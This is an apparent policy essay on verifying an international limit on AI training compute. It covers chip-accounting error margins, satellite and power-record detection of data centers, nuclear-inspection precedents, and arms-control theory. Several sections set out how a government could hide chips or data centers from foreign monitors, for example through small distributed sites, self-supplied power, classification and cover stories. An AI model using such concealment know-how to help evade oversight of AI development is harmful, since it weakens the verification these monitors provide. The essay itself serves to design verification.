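In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to estimate how many of the world's chips could be hidden. Of 20.2 million chips, 15.7 million could be traced to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expected, without a calculation, that most of these could be traced as well, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for, and they took that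 as a rough limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

These "chips" appear to be H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates these by dividing a chip's 8-bit operations per second by an Nvidia H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, so the total must be about 20 million.

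The unit matters because inspectors count physical chips rather than H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s, and Huawei to make 1.5 million, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. If one million H100-equivalents were missing, that could therefore mean about 256,000 of Nvidia's 2026 chips or 1.7 million of Huawei's.

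The figures also describe the end of 2025 and are already out of date, since Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is larger than the entire stock in the estimate. If the same share of chips were unaccounted for at the end of 2026, the number missing would rise from one million to more than two million.

The essay *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* assumes that chips take about three months to go from sale to operation, which implies that only 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then. If every country had declared only its running chips at that point, four million would have been missing from the count without anyone cheating. An agreement would need a rule for when a chip enters the count, and a way to inspect chips in transit.

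"Traced" also overstates the method, because Epoch AI allocated chips to owners statistically instead of following individual chips. How well this works depends on what the owner discloses. CoreWeave's securities filings give chip counts and power capacity, so Epoch AI can estimate the company's installed stock at between 758,000 and 805,000 H100-equivalents. Google designs its own chips, and the estimate for those ranges from 3.1 million to 4.5 million. That 1.4 million spread is larger than the million chips supposedly missing worldwide.

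Bookkeeping mistakes can be as large as the quantity a monitor is looking for. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error in its handling of Oracle's chips that had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. The error was easy to fix because the data was open. A foreign monitor would find it harder to correct such an error after wrongly accusing a government of hiding a million chips.

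Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of one million is a reasonable guess at the scale of the problem, but it is too uncertain to use as an upper limit in a treaty. It also covers the whole world, but a monitor needs a figure for one country.

### How a small error hides a large cluster

Suppose a country has acquired 5 million chips and a monitor knows that number to within 2%. This would be good accounting, since even Epoch AI's range for CoreWeave is about 3% either way. But 2% of 5 million is 100,000 chips, enough for a large training cluster.

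Errors in the other figures widen the margin. In the example below, the best estimate is that no chips are missing, and inspectors have verified the declared number exactly. All the margins are invented except the closed-books margin for chips acquired. That one is 18%, the uncertainty in Epoch AI's range for Google's own chips.

| | Best estimate | Several private companies | State buyer, open books | State buyer, closed books |
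|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired | 5,000,000 | ± 100,000 | ± 10,000 | ± 900,000 |
| Exported | 300,000 | ± 30,000 | ± 3,000 | ± 30,000 |
| Retired | 200,000 | ± 40,000 | ± 10,000 | ± 100,000 |
| Declared | 4,500,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing | 0 | ± 112,000 | ± 14,000 | ± 906,000 |

Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined margin is the square root of the sum of their squares. For the private companies, the margin is √(100² + 30² + 40²), or about 112 thousand.

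Whether consolidation makes chips easier to account for depends on whether the state opens its books to the monitor. If it does, the monitor can match every purchase order against the factory's shipping record, and has only one buyer's orders to check. The margin for unreported chips then falls to 14,000, an eighth of what it was with private companies. If the books stay closed, the margin rises to 906,000, eight times the private figure.

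The table understates how many chips a closed state could hide because it treats the errors as accidental. A government that writes all the records can overstate exports and retirements while understating purchases, so that every error lowers the number of chips it appears to have. The error margins then add up instead of partly cancelling, and the closed-books figure becomes 1,030,000. Private companies could do the same only by coordinating their false reports. Open books help only if someone outside the government's control, such as a foreign factory, holds a second copy of the important numbers.

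Even the narrowest margin in the table is too wide for some proposed rules. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. If each missing chip equaled one H100, a 14,000-chip margin could conceal 875 clusters of that size. Accounting is useful for detecting large diversions, but enforcing a rule this strict would require other methods for small ones.

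### North Korea and South Africa

Nuclear inspectors have used the same kind of subtraction for decades, including in North Korea, where the state owned everything. In May 1992 North Korea gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) its first declaration of nuclear material. It reported about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. The government ran the reactor and the separation plant and kept all the records, so inspectors had no independent records to check the declaration against.

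Inspectors could date the plutonium itself, because one form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate and chemical separation removes the americium. Their samples from the plant indicated several separations between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste supposedly from the same operation. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites that it suspected of holding undeclared waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

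Accounting showed in less than a year that the declaration was false, but it could not establish how much plutonium was missing, which could have been grams or kilograms. US intelligence agencies thought it might be enough for one or two bombs. To narrow the range, the inspectors needed access to the two sites they were not allowed to visit.

Checking South Africa's declared nuclear material took about two years, even with the government's cooperation. The country had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It declared its nuclear material that autumn, and President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons program in March 1993. The IAEA's early calculations for the enrichment plant showed an apparent discrepancy in the amount of uranium-235, so inspectors went through years of daily operating records to see whether the plant could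 have produced more than the government had declared. Later in 1993, the agency reported that it had found no sign that the inventory was incomplete.

That took about two years, with a willing government, surviving records and a program that had already ended. The IAEA did not conclude until 2010 that all nuclear material in South Africa was in peaceful use, but that date exaggerates the difficulty, because the broader finding also depended on an additional inspection agreement that South Africa signed in 2002.

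A chip inspector would have some of the same problems, but without chemical evidence to help. A chip doesn't show how many others came off the same production line. The stock of chips would also keep changing during the investigation. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, quarterly sales would be about six times larger after a two-year investigation. Chips missing at the start would matter less by then, but the monitor would have far more new ones to account for.

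### Counting from the factory

The supply chain is the closest substitute for the plutonium samples. An advanced AI chip needs a processor cut from a silicon wafer, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging process that joins them. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes calculating how many parts Epoch's chip sales estimates would require, then comparing the result with independent estimates of supply. A government that secretly made 100,000 chips would also have to hide the wafers and memory used to make them.

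Scher and Thiergart go further and argue that monitors should put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for secret data centers. Secret data centers may be hard to spot, and if a developer spreads training across many of them, a monitor could find most and still miss the violation. The developer needs chips however it arranges them, and chips come from a narrow supply chain. Scher and Thiergart would still watch data centers, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

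The chip supply chain depends on very few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates their packaging. Three firms, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, make the high-bandwidth memory. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors would follow each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation at a monitored site, and the agreement would block transfers elsewhere. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop production.

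Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today because factories for frontier chips are too large and complex to build in secret. It would also narrow the search for hidden sites, which could contain only chips made before the agreement. Those older chips would be harder to account for, because factory inspections that begin in 2027 cannot show where a chip went in 2025. The monitor would still have to trace them through sales records and whatever records the owners kept.

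Who owns the chip factories therefore matters more to a foreign monitor than who owns the data centers. If the chips come from abroad, a foreign company will know how many it shipped, even if the government has nationalized every AI developer in the country.

### The United States and China

A US state project could absorb Nvidia along with the AI laboratories, but it would still order its most advanced chips from TSMC. Although TSMC now has a plant in Arizona, it remains a Taiwanese company with its own production records. Washington could not easily make those records match a false declaration of its chips.

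A foreign monitor might not be able to see the chipmaker's shipment records. If China were the monitor, it would be asking a Taiwanese company to disclose its shipments to the United States, Taiwan's main military supporter. Taiwan's government might refuse even without pressure from Washington. An international body might have more success, but the agreement would have to give it access to the factories as well as the data centers.

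The American stock is also so large that a small counting error could hide many chips. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. That share of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025 is about 14.5 million. A 2% error would be 290,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of what Huawei is expected to produce in 2026.

China has far less compute, but outsiders know much less about it. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because information on the country's computing infrastructure is limited. Legally imported and domestically made chips come to about 1.12 million H100-equivalents. For smuggled chips, Epoch AI gives a median of 660,000 through the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, which is wider than the entire legal and domestic stock.

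Epoch AI estimated the smuggling in two ways. The first started with the roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists said had been diverted and scaled that figure up for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China's gray market by the amount each sold, which gave 700,000. The second method works because dealers want customers, so they can be found. In 2024, Wall Street Journal reporters counted more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them.

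A state project that did its own smuggling would not need intermediaries. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through intermediaries whom reporters could in principle detect, and says schemes run entirely by the final buyer are harder to learn about. If the state became the buyer, an estimate based on intermediaries would capture little of the trade. The monitor would have to rely on evidence from the places outside China where the chips first go missing.

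Domestic production is the longer-term difficulty. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's output in computing power. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also gives a figure of 4%, even with an aggressive assumption of two million Huawei chips. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reported that Huawei's rival Cambricon was also set to take a larger share of the domestic market. If China left 10% of Huawei's 2026 output off a declaration, 150,000 chips, or 88,000 H100-equivalents, would go unreported.

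Foreign suppliers' sales records can still provide a partial check. Huawei's leading chip in 2025 used processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, much of it stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI's breakdown for 2026 includes 430,000 chips using foreign memory from the stockpile or earlier smuggling, and another 80,000 using newly smuggled memory. Together, these make up about a third of the year's chips. The records are better for stockpiled memory than for smuggled memory, because the paperwork for smuggled memory lists the wrong buyer.

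The other two-thirds use Chinese memory, and the foreign share is likely to shrink. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would have enough capacity to replace TSMC's processors. Memory is the tighter limit. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, so for the next few years China could hide only a modest amount of compute, by American standards, through a fully domestic supply chain.

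A formal state project would affect these figures less in China than in the United States, where it would make secret the filings of companies that now disclose a good deal. In China, the larger change will come when domestic factories can supply the memory as well as the processors. Foreign monitors will then no longer be able to work out how many chips China makes from foreign companies' sales records, and will need inspectors inside Chinese factories to get an independent number.

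## Finding undeclared data centers: what a government can hide and what outsiders can see

Chip accounting can show that chips are missing, but not where they are. To find them, a monitor has to identify the building that houses them, usually from a distance and without the owner's help. Analysts can already do this well for very large sites, but hardly at all for small ones. A state project could make mid-sized sites harder to find, because it would combine a government's control over land, power and records with the AI industry's chips and engineers.

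### What shows from outside

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group catalogs large AI data centers, lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Clearing the land and putting up the buildings takes many months and is also visible. Infrared images can help too, because a working data center may stay at a steady temperature all day. Baker and colleagues add that data centers need many specialized components besides chips, so suppliers' documents can reveal an undeclared site.

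Analysts can estimate a site's size by counting and measuring the cooling units. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing power draw to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so when it estimates 100 MW, the true figure is usually between about 70 and 140 MW.

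Some errors are much larger. Epoch AI's analysts first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building that size, because they had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, though each can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips pack more power into less space.

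Satellites can also track a site in a country that publishes little. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a campus in Inner Mongolia where land clearing began in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025. By August 2026 the campus had an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with computing equipment that could draw 170 MW. Analysts used the colored streaks that spinning fans leave in satellite images to judge which buildings were operating. But the computing estimate also relies on company disclosures and a reported figure for how full the racks are, and China was not hiding the project, which began with an official ceremony.

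Satellite images can expose false claims about a known site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with its developer's announcements. In April 2025 the developer reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August.

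Finding an unknown site is much harder. Epoch AI usually starts with news reports, company announcements or other databases. It found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, after the New York Times reported that the company was building in the area. Analysts then searched images of the county for cleared land and recognized the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are not well suited to finding data centers from scratch.

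Epoch AI's catalog covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%, compared with 15% in the earlier data that Koopmanschap and Barten used. The best public catalog is therefore missing roughly half the world's capacity, even though most owners of that missing capacity have presumably made no effort to hide it. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and other sources, but they too have to find a site before they can measure it.

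### How detection changes with size

The servers for 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW per chip, according to Scher and Thiergart. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a whole facility typically draws about 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment. The site would therefore need about 170 MW, enough for some 170,000 American homes. At the same rates, 5,000 H100s need about 6.5 MW for the servers and 8.5 MW for the whole site.

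Less efficient chips need more electricity for the same computing power. Horinger's 170 MW for 81,000 H100-equivalents is about 2.1 kilowatts each, so a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents of similar Huawei chips would need about 210 MW for its computing equipment alone. For now, this would make a Chinese site built with domestic chips somewhat easier to spot than one with the same computing power built with Nvidia chips.

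The table below combines this arithmetic with the physical signs that Koopmanschap and Barten describe and with Scher and colleagues' ratings of satellite and aerial surveillance for international verification. The last column shows how long each cluster would need to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the most that Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would allow for training a model.

| H100-equivalents at one site | Power for servers | Visible signs | Satellite and aerial surveillance | Time to reach the draft limit |
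|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Substation, power lines and large cooling plant | Very useful | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | Cooling plant unusually large for the building | Very useful | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | Somewhat useful | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | Nothing distinctive | Not useful | 117 days |

The sharpest increase in detectability comes at around 10,000 chips. A data center of that size can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but a row of cooling towers looks out of place on a building that small. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software searching satellite images found every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below it. They caution that their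 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public study, so agencies with better tools may be able to find smaller sites.

Electricity records become much less useful at about the same point. A utility would notice a steady 10 MW load, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw power in the same way. There are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as very useful to a foreign monitor for sites of 10,000 chips or more, and give it no role for smaller sites. Unusual power use would only identify a building to inspect, and they suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminum smelter to check what is inside.

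These judgments assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They also say that there is little research on concealment and that the uncertainty is large.

A foreign monitor can use satellites without permission, but it needs access to airspace to fly a survey aircraft and the utility's cooperation to search electricity records. A government under suspicion could refuse both. The monitor might therefore have only satellites to find the sites it most wants to find, unless the agreement guarantees more access.

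The rule determines how large a site the monitor has to find. A site with 1,000 chips could exceed the draft agreement's limit in 12 days, and satellites do not reliably detect sites that small. If the rule applied only to the largest training runs, the monitor would be looking for sites that are much easier to see.

Over time, a secret project that tried to keep up with the frontier at one site would become easier to see, while one that needed only a fixed amount of computing would become harder to see. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' computing power per watt grows about 1.6 times a year. If that continues, a site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would need about 50 MW after two years and about 12 MW after five. But Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year.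 At these rates, the largest site's power draw would roughly double each year, even with better chips.

### Training spread over many sites

Distributed training could let a developer avoid building one large site. In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging a summary of the changes with the other sites. If the sites synchronize every 100 steps instead of every step, they send roughly a hundredth as much data.

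Google has published some of the strongest evidence that distributed training works. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google team let groups of chips train without waiting for one another, and the resulting models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google used the method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four U.S. regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The model matched the quality of one trained in a single data center.

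Google ran its experiments on only thousands of real chips and simulated the hardware failures that millions would produce. In the simulation with 2.4 million chips, a conventional training run that could drop failed chips spent 40% of its time on useful work, compared with 86% for a run split into 16 groups. Companies therefore have an ordinary reason to split their training runs. If every large developer did so, a monitor could not treat heavy traffic between data centers as a sign of cheating.

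Spreading training across many sites still raises its cost. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modeled an evader who uses only very small sites with slow internet connections. Training with 10<sup>25</sup> operations cost about three times as much as it would at one site. The penalty grew with scale because copies of the model trained at many sites drift apart. Rahman estimated hardware costs of $31 million for 10<sup>25</sup> operations and $3.8 billion for 10<sup>26</sup>, or about 120 times as much for ten times the computing. Costs rise much less steeply with larger sites, which a government could afford.

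Scher and Thiergart's example of 20 sites with 5,000 chips each is closer to what a state might do. Each site would need about 6.5 MW for its servers, below the 10 MW at which satellite detection becomes reliable. By contrast, an Epoch AI study that Rahman summarizes imagined 23 linked data centers drawing 10 GW in total, a plan meant to get around the limits of local power grids. Those sites would average more than 400 MW, so each would be conspicuous even though the project is distributed.

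Having more sites also gives the monitor more chances to find one. If each of 20 sites independently had a 5% chance of discovery, the monitor would have a 64% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>). If the chance were 1% per site, that figure would fall to 18%. But the sites would not be independent, because whatever hid one would probably hide the rest. Rahman also points out that a monitor who found one small site might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger training run.

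Ansari warns that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training methods keep improving. But a violator who distributes training still needs at least as many chips, and usually more because the process is less efficient. Most of the countermeasures Rahman recommends, such as chip tracking, financial investigation and protection for whistleblowers, do not depend on finding a large building. Rahman also recommends that registration rules count a cluster's memory as well as its speed, since memory limits the size of the model it can train.

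### What a government has that a company lacks

Private companies building data centers have to deal with neighbors, utilities and local officials. In Memphis, Elon Musk's xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center. In spring 2025, photographs from a flight commissioned to check the site showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after complaints from the public. The local utility had also published an annotated satellite image showing where two of the site's substations were.

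A government could prevent much of this monitoring on its own land. It can close the ground and airspace around a site, and it may be able to exempt the site from public permits or keep the permits secret. Permits for backup generators often show how much power a data center will need, and the applications sometimes include blueprints and the owner's name. Without these documents, a foreign monitor would still have its satellites but would lose many of the leads it uses to decide where to point them.

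Governments can also supply their own electricity, which keeps a site's demand out of a commercial utility's records. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state could plausibly power a large data center by itself. The site would still have to release its heat, and the state would also have to build and staff the power plant.

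States can also spend more on construction. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) calls data centers "costly to conceal" and says underground facilities are available but expensive. Intelligence agencies already have ways to detect underground construction, though these may not show what the construction is for. The necessary sensors must also be near the suspected site, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country.

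### What consolidation itself adds

The United States and China already have closed military land, secret budgets and classified computing, so consolidation matters here only to the extent that it would add to them.

Skilled people are probably the most important addition. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip manufacturing. A secret program beside a private industry would have to recruit some of them from companies, where colleagues might notice if several senior engineers left for jobs they could not describe. A state project could order them to transfer, and they could take its code and trained models with them. Satellites would not help detect this. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds that data centers and chips are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint.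 Inspectors at the declared sites might notice that important people were missing, but only if they knew who was supposed to be there.

The government would also already have the chips. In a country with private developers, a secret program has to buy chips or take them from a company, and either step can leave a record with someone outside the program. A state project could move chips between its own buildings. The monitor would then depend on the chip count at the declared site and on an independent record of how many chips the project had received.

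Consolidation also gives a government a cover story for an undeclared data center. Foreign analysts would expect to see guarded data centers in a country with a state project, whereas a government that left all frontier AI work to companies would have to explain why it needed one. The government running a state project could describe the site as a planned expansion or as military computing outside the agreement. Satellites are unlikely to show whether the site contains AI chips, so they could not settle the question.

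But consolidation would help the monitor in one way, by making an undeclared AI site stronger evidence of cheating. In a country with many private operators, some will leave sites off the declaration by mistake. If 30 undeclared sites are honest omissions and one belongs to a secret program, a monitor who finds one of them at random has only a 1-in-31 chance of having found the secret program. A single state operator should make far fewer such mistakes. The monitor gets this benefit only if the state project takes over most of the country's AI chips, including those that companies use for ordinary services.

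The size of the hidden site determines how much these changes matter. A site with several hundred thousand chips would be hard to hide, whoever owned it. At 1,000 chips, remote detection is already so weak that consolidation could hardly make it worse. The effect is likely largest between about 10,000 and 100,000 chips, where a foreign monitor has a fair chance of seeing the building but needs other information to recognize it as a data center. A state project would make that information scarcer and give the government a better excuse for the building.

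### Iraq's inspected sites and its hidden program

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted regular inspections. IAEA inspectors visited its research reactors and nuclear fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. In November 1990 they could still account for all the material Iraq had declared.

Iraq was meanwhile building an industrial plant at Tarmiya to enrich uranium with large electromagnets. It had started a second plant at Ash Sharqat and was developing centrifuges, another enrichment technology. Some of the secret research took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the inspectors did not visit because routine inspections covered only places where Iraq had declared nuclear material. Iraq's declaration was accurate about the material they checked but omitted a weapons program.

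Western intelligence agencies did not recognize Tarmiya as an enrichment plant before the 1991 Gulf War. After Iraq's defeat, a UN Security Council resolution gave inspectors access to undeclared sites. That June, a defector and satellite images helped the inspectors catch up with a convoy of trucks carrying parts of the magnets. Iraqi guards fired warning shots, but the inspectors took photographs, and Iraq admitted to the enrichment program in July.

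Tarmiya was a large industrial site, so its size alone did not reveal its purpose. Iraq's legitimate nuclear work also helped the secret program by training scientists and giving them a guarded place to work. A state AI project could help hide a data center in the same way. The Iraqi case shows that a government can follow the rules at its declared sites while using the same institution to cheat elsewhere. It does not show that private ownership would have exposed the program sooner, because Iraq had no private nuclear industry for comparison.

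The IAEA responded by asking for more information and wider access. In 1992 its board reaffirmed the agency's right to request special inspections at undeclared sites, a power it used without success in North Korea the following year. In 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a template for agreements that countries can add to their existing inspection arrangements. A country that accepts it must report more of its nuclear activity, including research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of parts for enrichment equipment. It must also describe every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to enter any of those buildings with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. They can also take environmental samples, which may reveal traces of undeclared work.

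An AI agreement could borrow most of this. Governments could declare large power and cooling installations as well as chips, and inspectors could have short-notice access to every building on a declared campus. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking the design of declared data centers for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. The agreement would also need a right to challenge inspections, which are visits to undeclared sites that a monitor finds suspicious.

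These powers would help against a state project only if its government accepted them in advance. About 140 countries have the Additional Protocol in force, but it is voluntary, and Iraq opened its undeclared sites only after losing a war. Environmental sampling would not help, because chips leave nothing in a building comparable to uranium particles. An empty hall with a large power supply would look suspicious, but it would not show how many chips had been there or what they had computed.

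## Classification and foreign inspectors: when a data center becomes a military secret

Inspection rights like those the IAEA gained after the Gulf War work only if a government lets inspectors in. A company that refuses foreign inspectors has to answer to its government, which may have promised them access. But a state project can refuse them because the building is classified, and the government that runs the project decides whether that justifies the refusal.

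### What classification changes

In the United States, Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, lets officials classify information if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. To see it, a person needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a work-related need to know. Foreign inspectors would normally have none of these.

The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A private developer's floor plans, chip counts and training records usually belong to the company, so officials generally can't classify them unless they come from government work or fall under an exception, such as the one for nuclear weapons data. If a state project took over the developer, all of these records would become government information, and an official could classify them without new legislation.

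A government can classify only some facts about a site. The National Security Agency acknowledges its data center in Utah, and reporters have published the site's size and power supply, but the equipment inside and the work done there are secret. How much secrecy hinders a monitor depends on which facts are secret.

| Fact kept secret | What outsiders may learn anyway | What a monitor can no longer do |
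|---|---|---|
| Location | Satellites find most very large sites | Visit, or match a building to a declaration |
| Size | Cooling equipment gives a rough estimate of power use | Check the declared capacity closely |
| Chip type and number | Little, except from suppliers | Compare the site with the national chip count |
| Workload | Almost nothing | Tell permitted work from forbidden training |

The order also lets officials classify a collection of individually harmless facts. A national chip registry could qualify, because a full list of sites and chip counts would show an enemy how much computing power the country has and where to strike it.

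Governments can waive classification rules for foreign inspectors. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union had to let each other's officers inspect their missile bases and see things that each government kept from its own citizens. Classification is therefore a weaker barrier than it looks if a government wants an agreement. The harder problem is that the government may have good reasons to keep inspectors out.

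### When openness becomes dangerous

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains these reasons with a model of two states. One could secretly build a weapon. The other can watch for this and respond by attacking or by building weapons of its own.

Without an agreement, a state has a reason to arm, because a stronger state gets better terms in later disputes. Its rival may respond by starting an arms race or attacking before the weapon is ready. Both states would avoid expense and risk by agreeing that the first won't arm, and the rival can use part of the money it saves to reward the first for complying. But the reward deters cheating only if the rival is likely to detect a violation and withdraw the reward.

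Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the condition for cheating not to pay is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the agreement's value to the cheater, *G* is what the cheater gains from a successful attempt compared with being punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. The cheater loses *S* if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then sees the weapon, or if the monitor detects the attempt first.

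With invented values of λ = 0.2, *S* = 10, *G* = 30 and *k* = 1, the monitor needs at least a 37.5% chance of detection. If *G* rises to 50, the required chance rises to 87.5%. A state that expected frontier AI to bring a decisive military advantage would have a very large *G*, so its rival would want to see nearly everything.

With better access, inspectors may also learn things unrelated to the agreement, such as where to aim a missile, whom to recruit as a spy or how weak the site's defenses are. Beyond some level of access, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting this knowledge than by keeping the agreement. The inspected state can foresee this and will refuse that much access.

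An agreement is possible only if inspectors can safely be given enough access to deter cheating. In the example, deterrence requires at least a 37.5% chance of detection. If an isolated data center could safely allow a 90% chance, any level from 37.5% to 90% would work. If the same chips stood beside a missile design office, it might be unsafe to go above 30%, and no level would work.

Coe and Vaynman's model implies that an agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. The obstacle is the other secrets that inspectors might see. The military value of AI makes this problem worse because inspectors need more access, but it would not rule out inspection by itself.

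In the model, monitors sometimes miss cheating but never raise a false alarm. Chip inspectors would raise many false alarms over things like failed processors and clerical errors, and each could prompt a demand for more access. Real agreements may therefore be harder to sustain than the model suggests.

A government that refuses inspections to protect other secrets can look as if it is hiding a violation, as Iraq did after the Gulf War. Coe and Vaynman report that Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. In 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that the programs were continuing, a judgment based almost entirely on presumption because Iraq had hidden so much before. A state AI project that was complying with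 an agreement could arouse the same suspicion by keeping inspectors away from military secrets in its data centers.

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a state if its military owns the sites than if civilian firms with no security role do. This is probably the strongest theoretical argument that consolidation would make foreign monitoring harder. But it depends on the project being military, because a state-owned data center that did only civilian research would hold few secrets useful to an attacker.

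### Civilian and military uses

Civilian ownership may not be enough to keep a data center open to foreign inspectors if the technology itself has military uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how dual use affected arms control for 24 weapons technologies. It compares them by how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses and how deeply each technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. A monitor needs more access when the uses are hard to distinguish, and that access reveals more about other military and economic activities when the technology is deeply integrated.

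| | Few uses, kept apart | Many uses, deeply integrated |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: agreements with several kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements that relied on intelligence or limited inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, modern drones and satellites: almost no agreements |

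Nuclear inspection is the encouraging precedent for AI. The same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so only inspectors can tell which it is making. States accepted these inspections partly because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about their tanks, ships or aircraft.

Satellites are a discouraging precedent for inspecting data centers. In the late 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, and the Soviets repeatedly asked for it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that they would never use the shuttle as a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. By then satellites also supported so many military and commercial activities that neither side would accept close inspection of them, and the talks failed.

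Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the same "dead zone" as satellites. But their evidence applies less to chips than to AI weapons, because they left out components such as microprocessors. A limit on the computing power used in every training run also differs from the rules they studied, because the monitor only has to measure the amount of training and doesn't need to know whether its purpose is military. This makes cheating easier to detect, but it doesn't protect the other secrets that inspectors might see.

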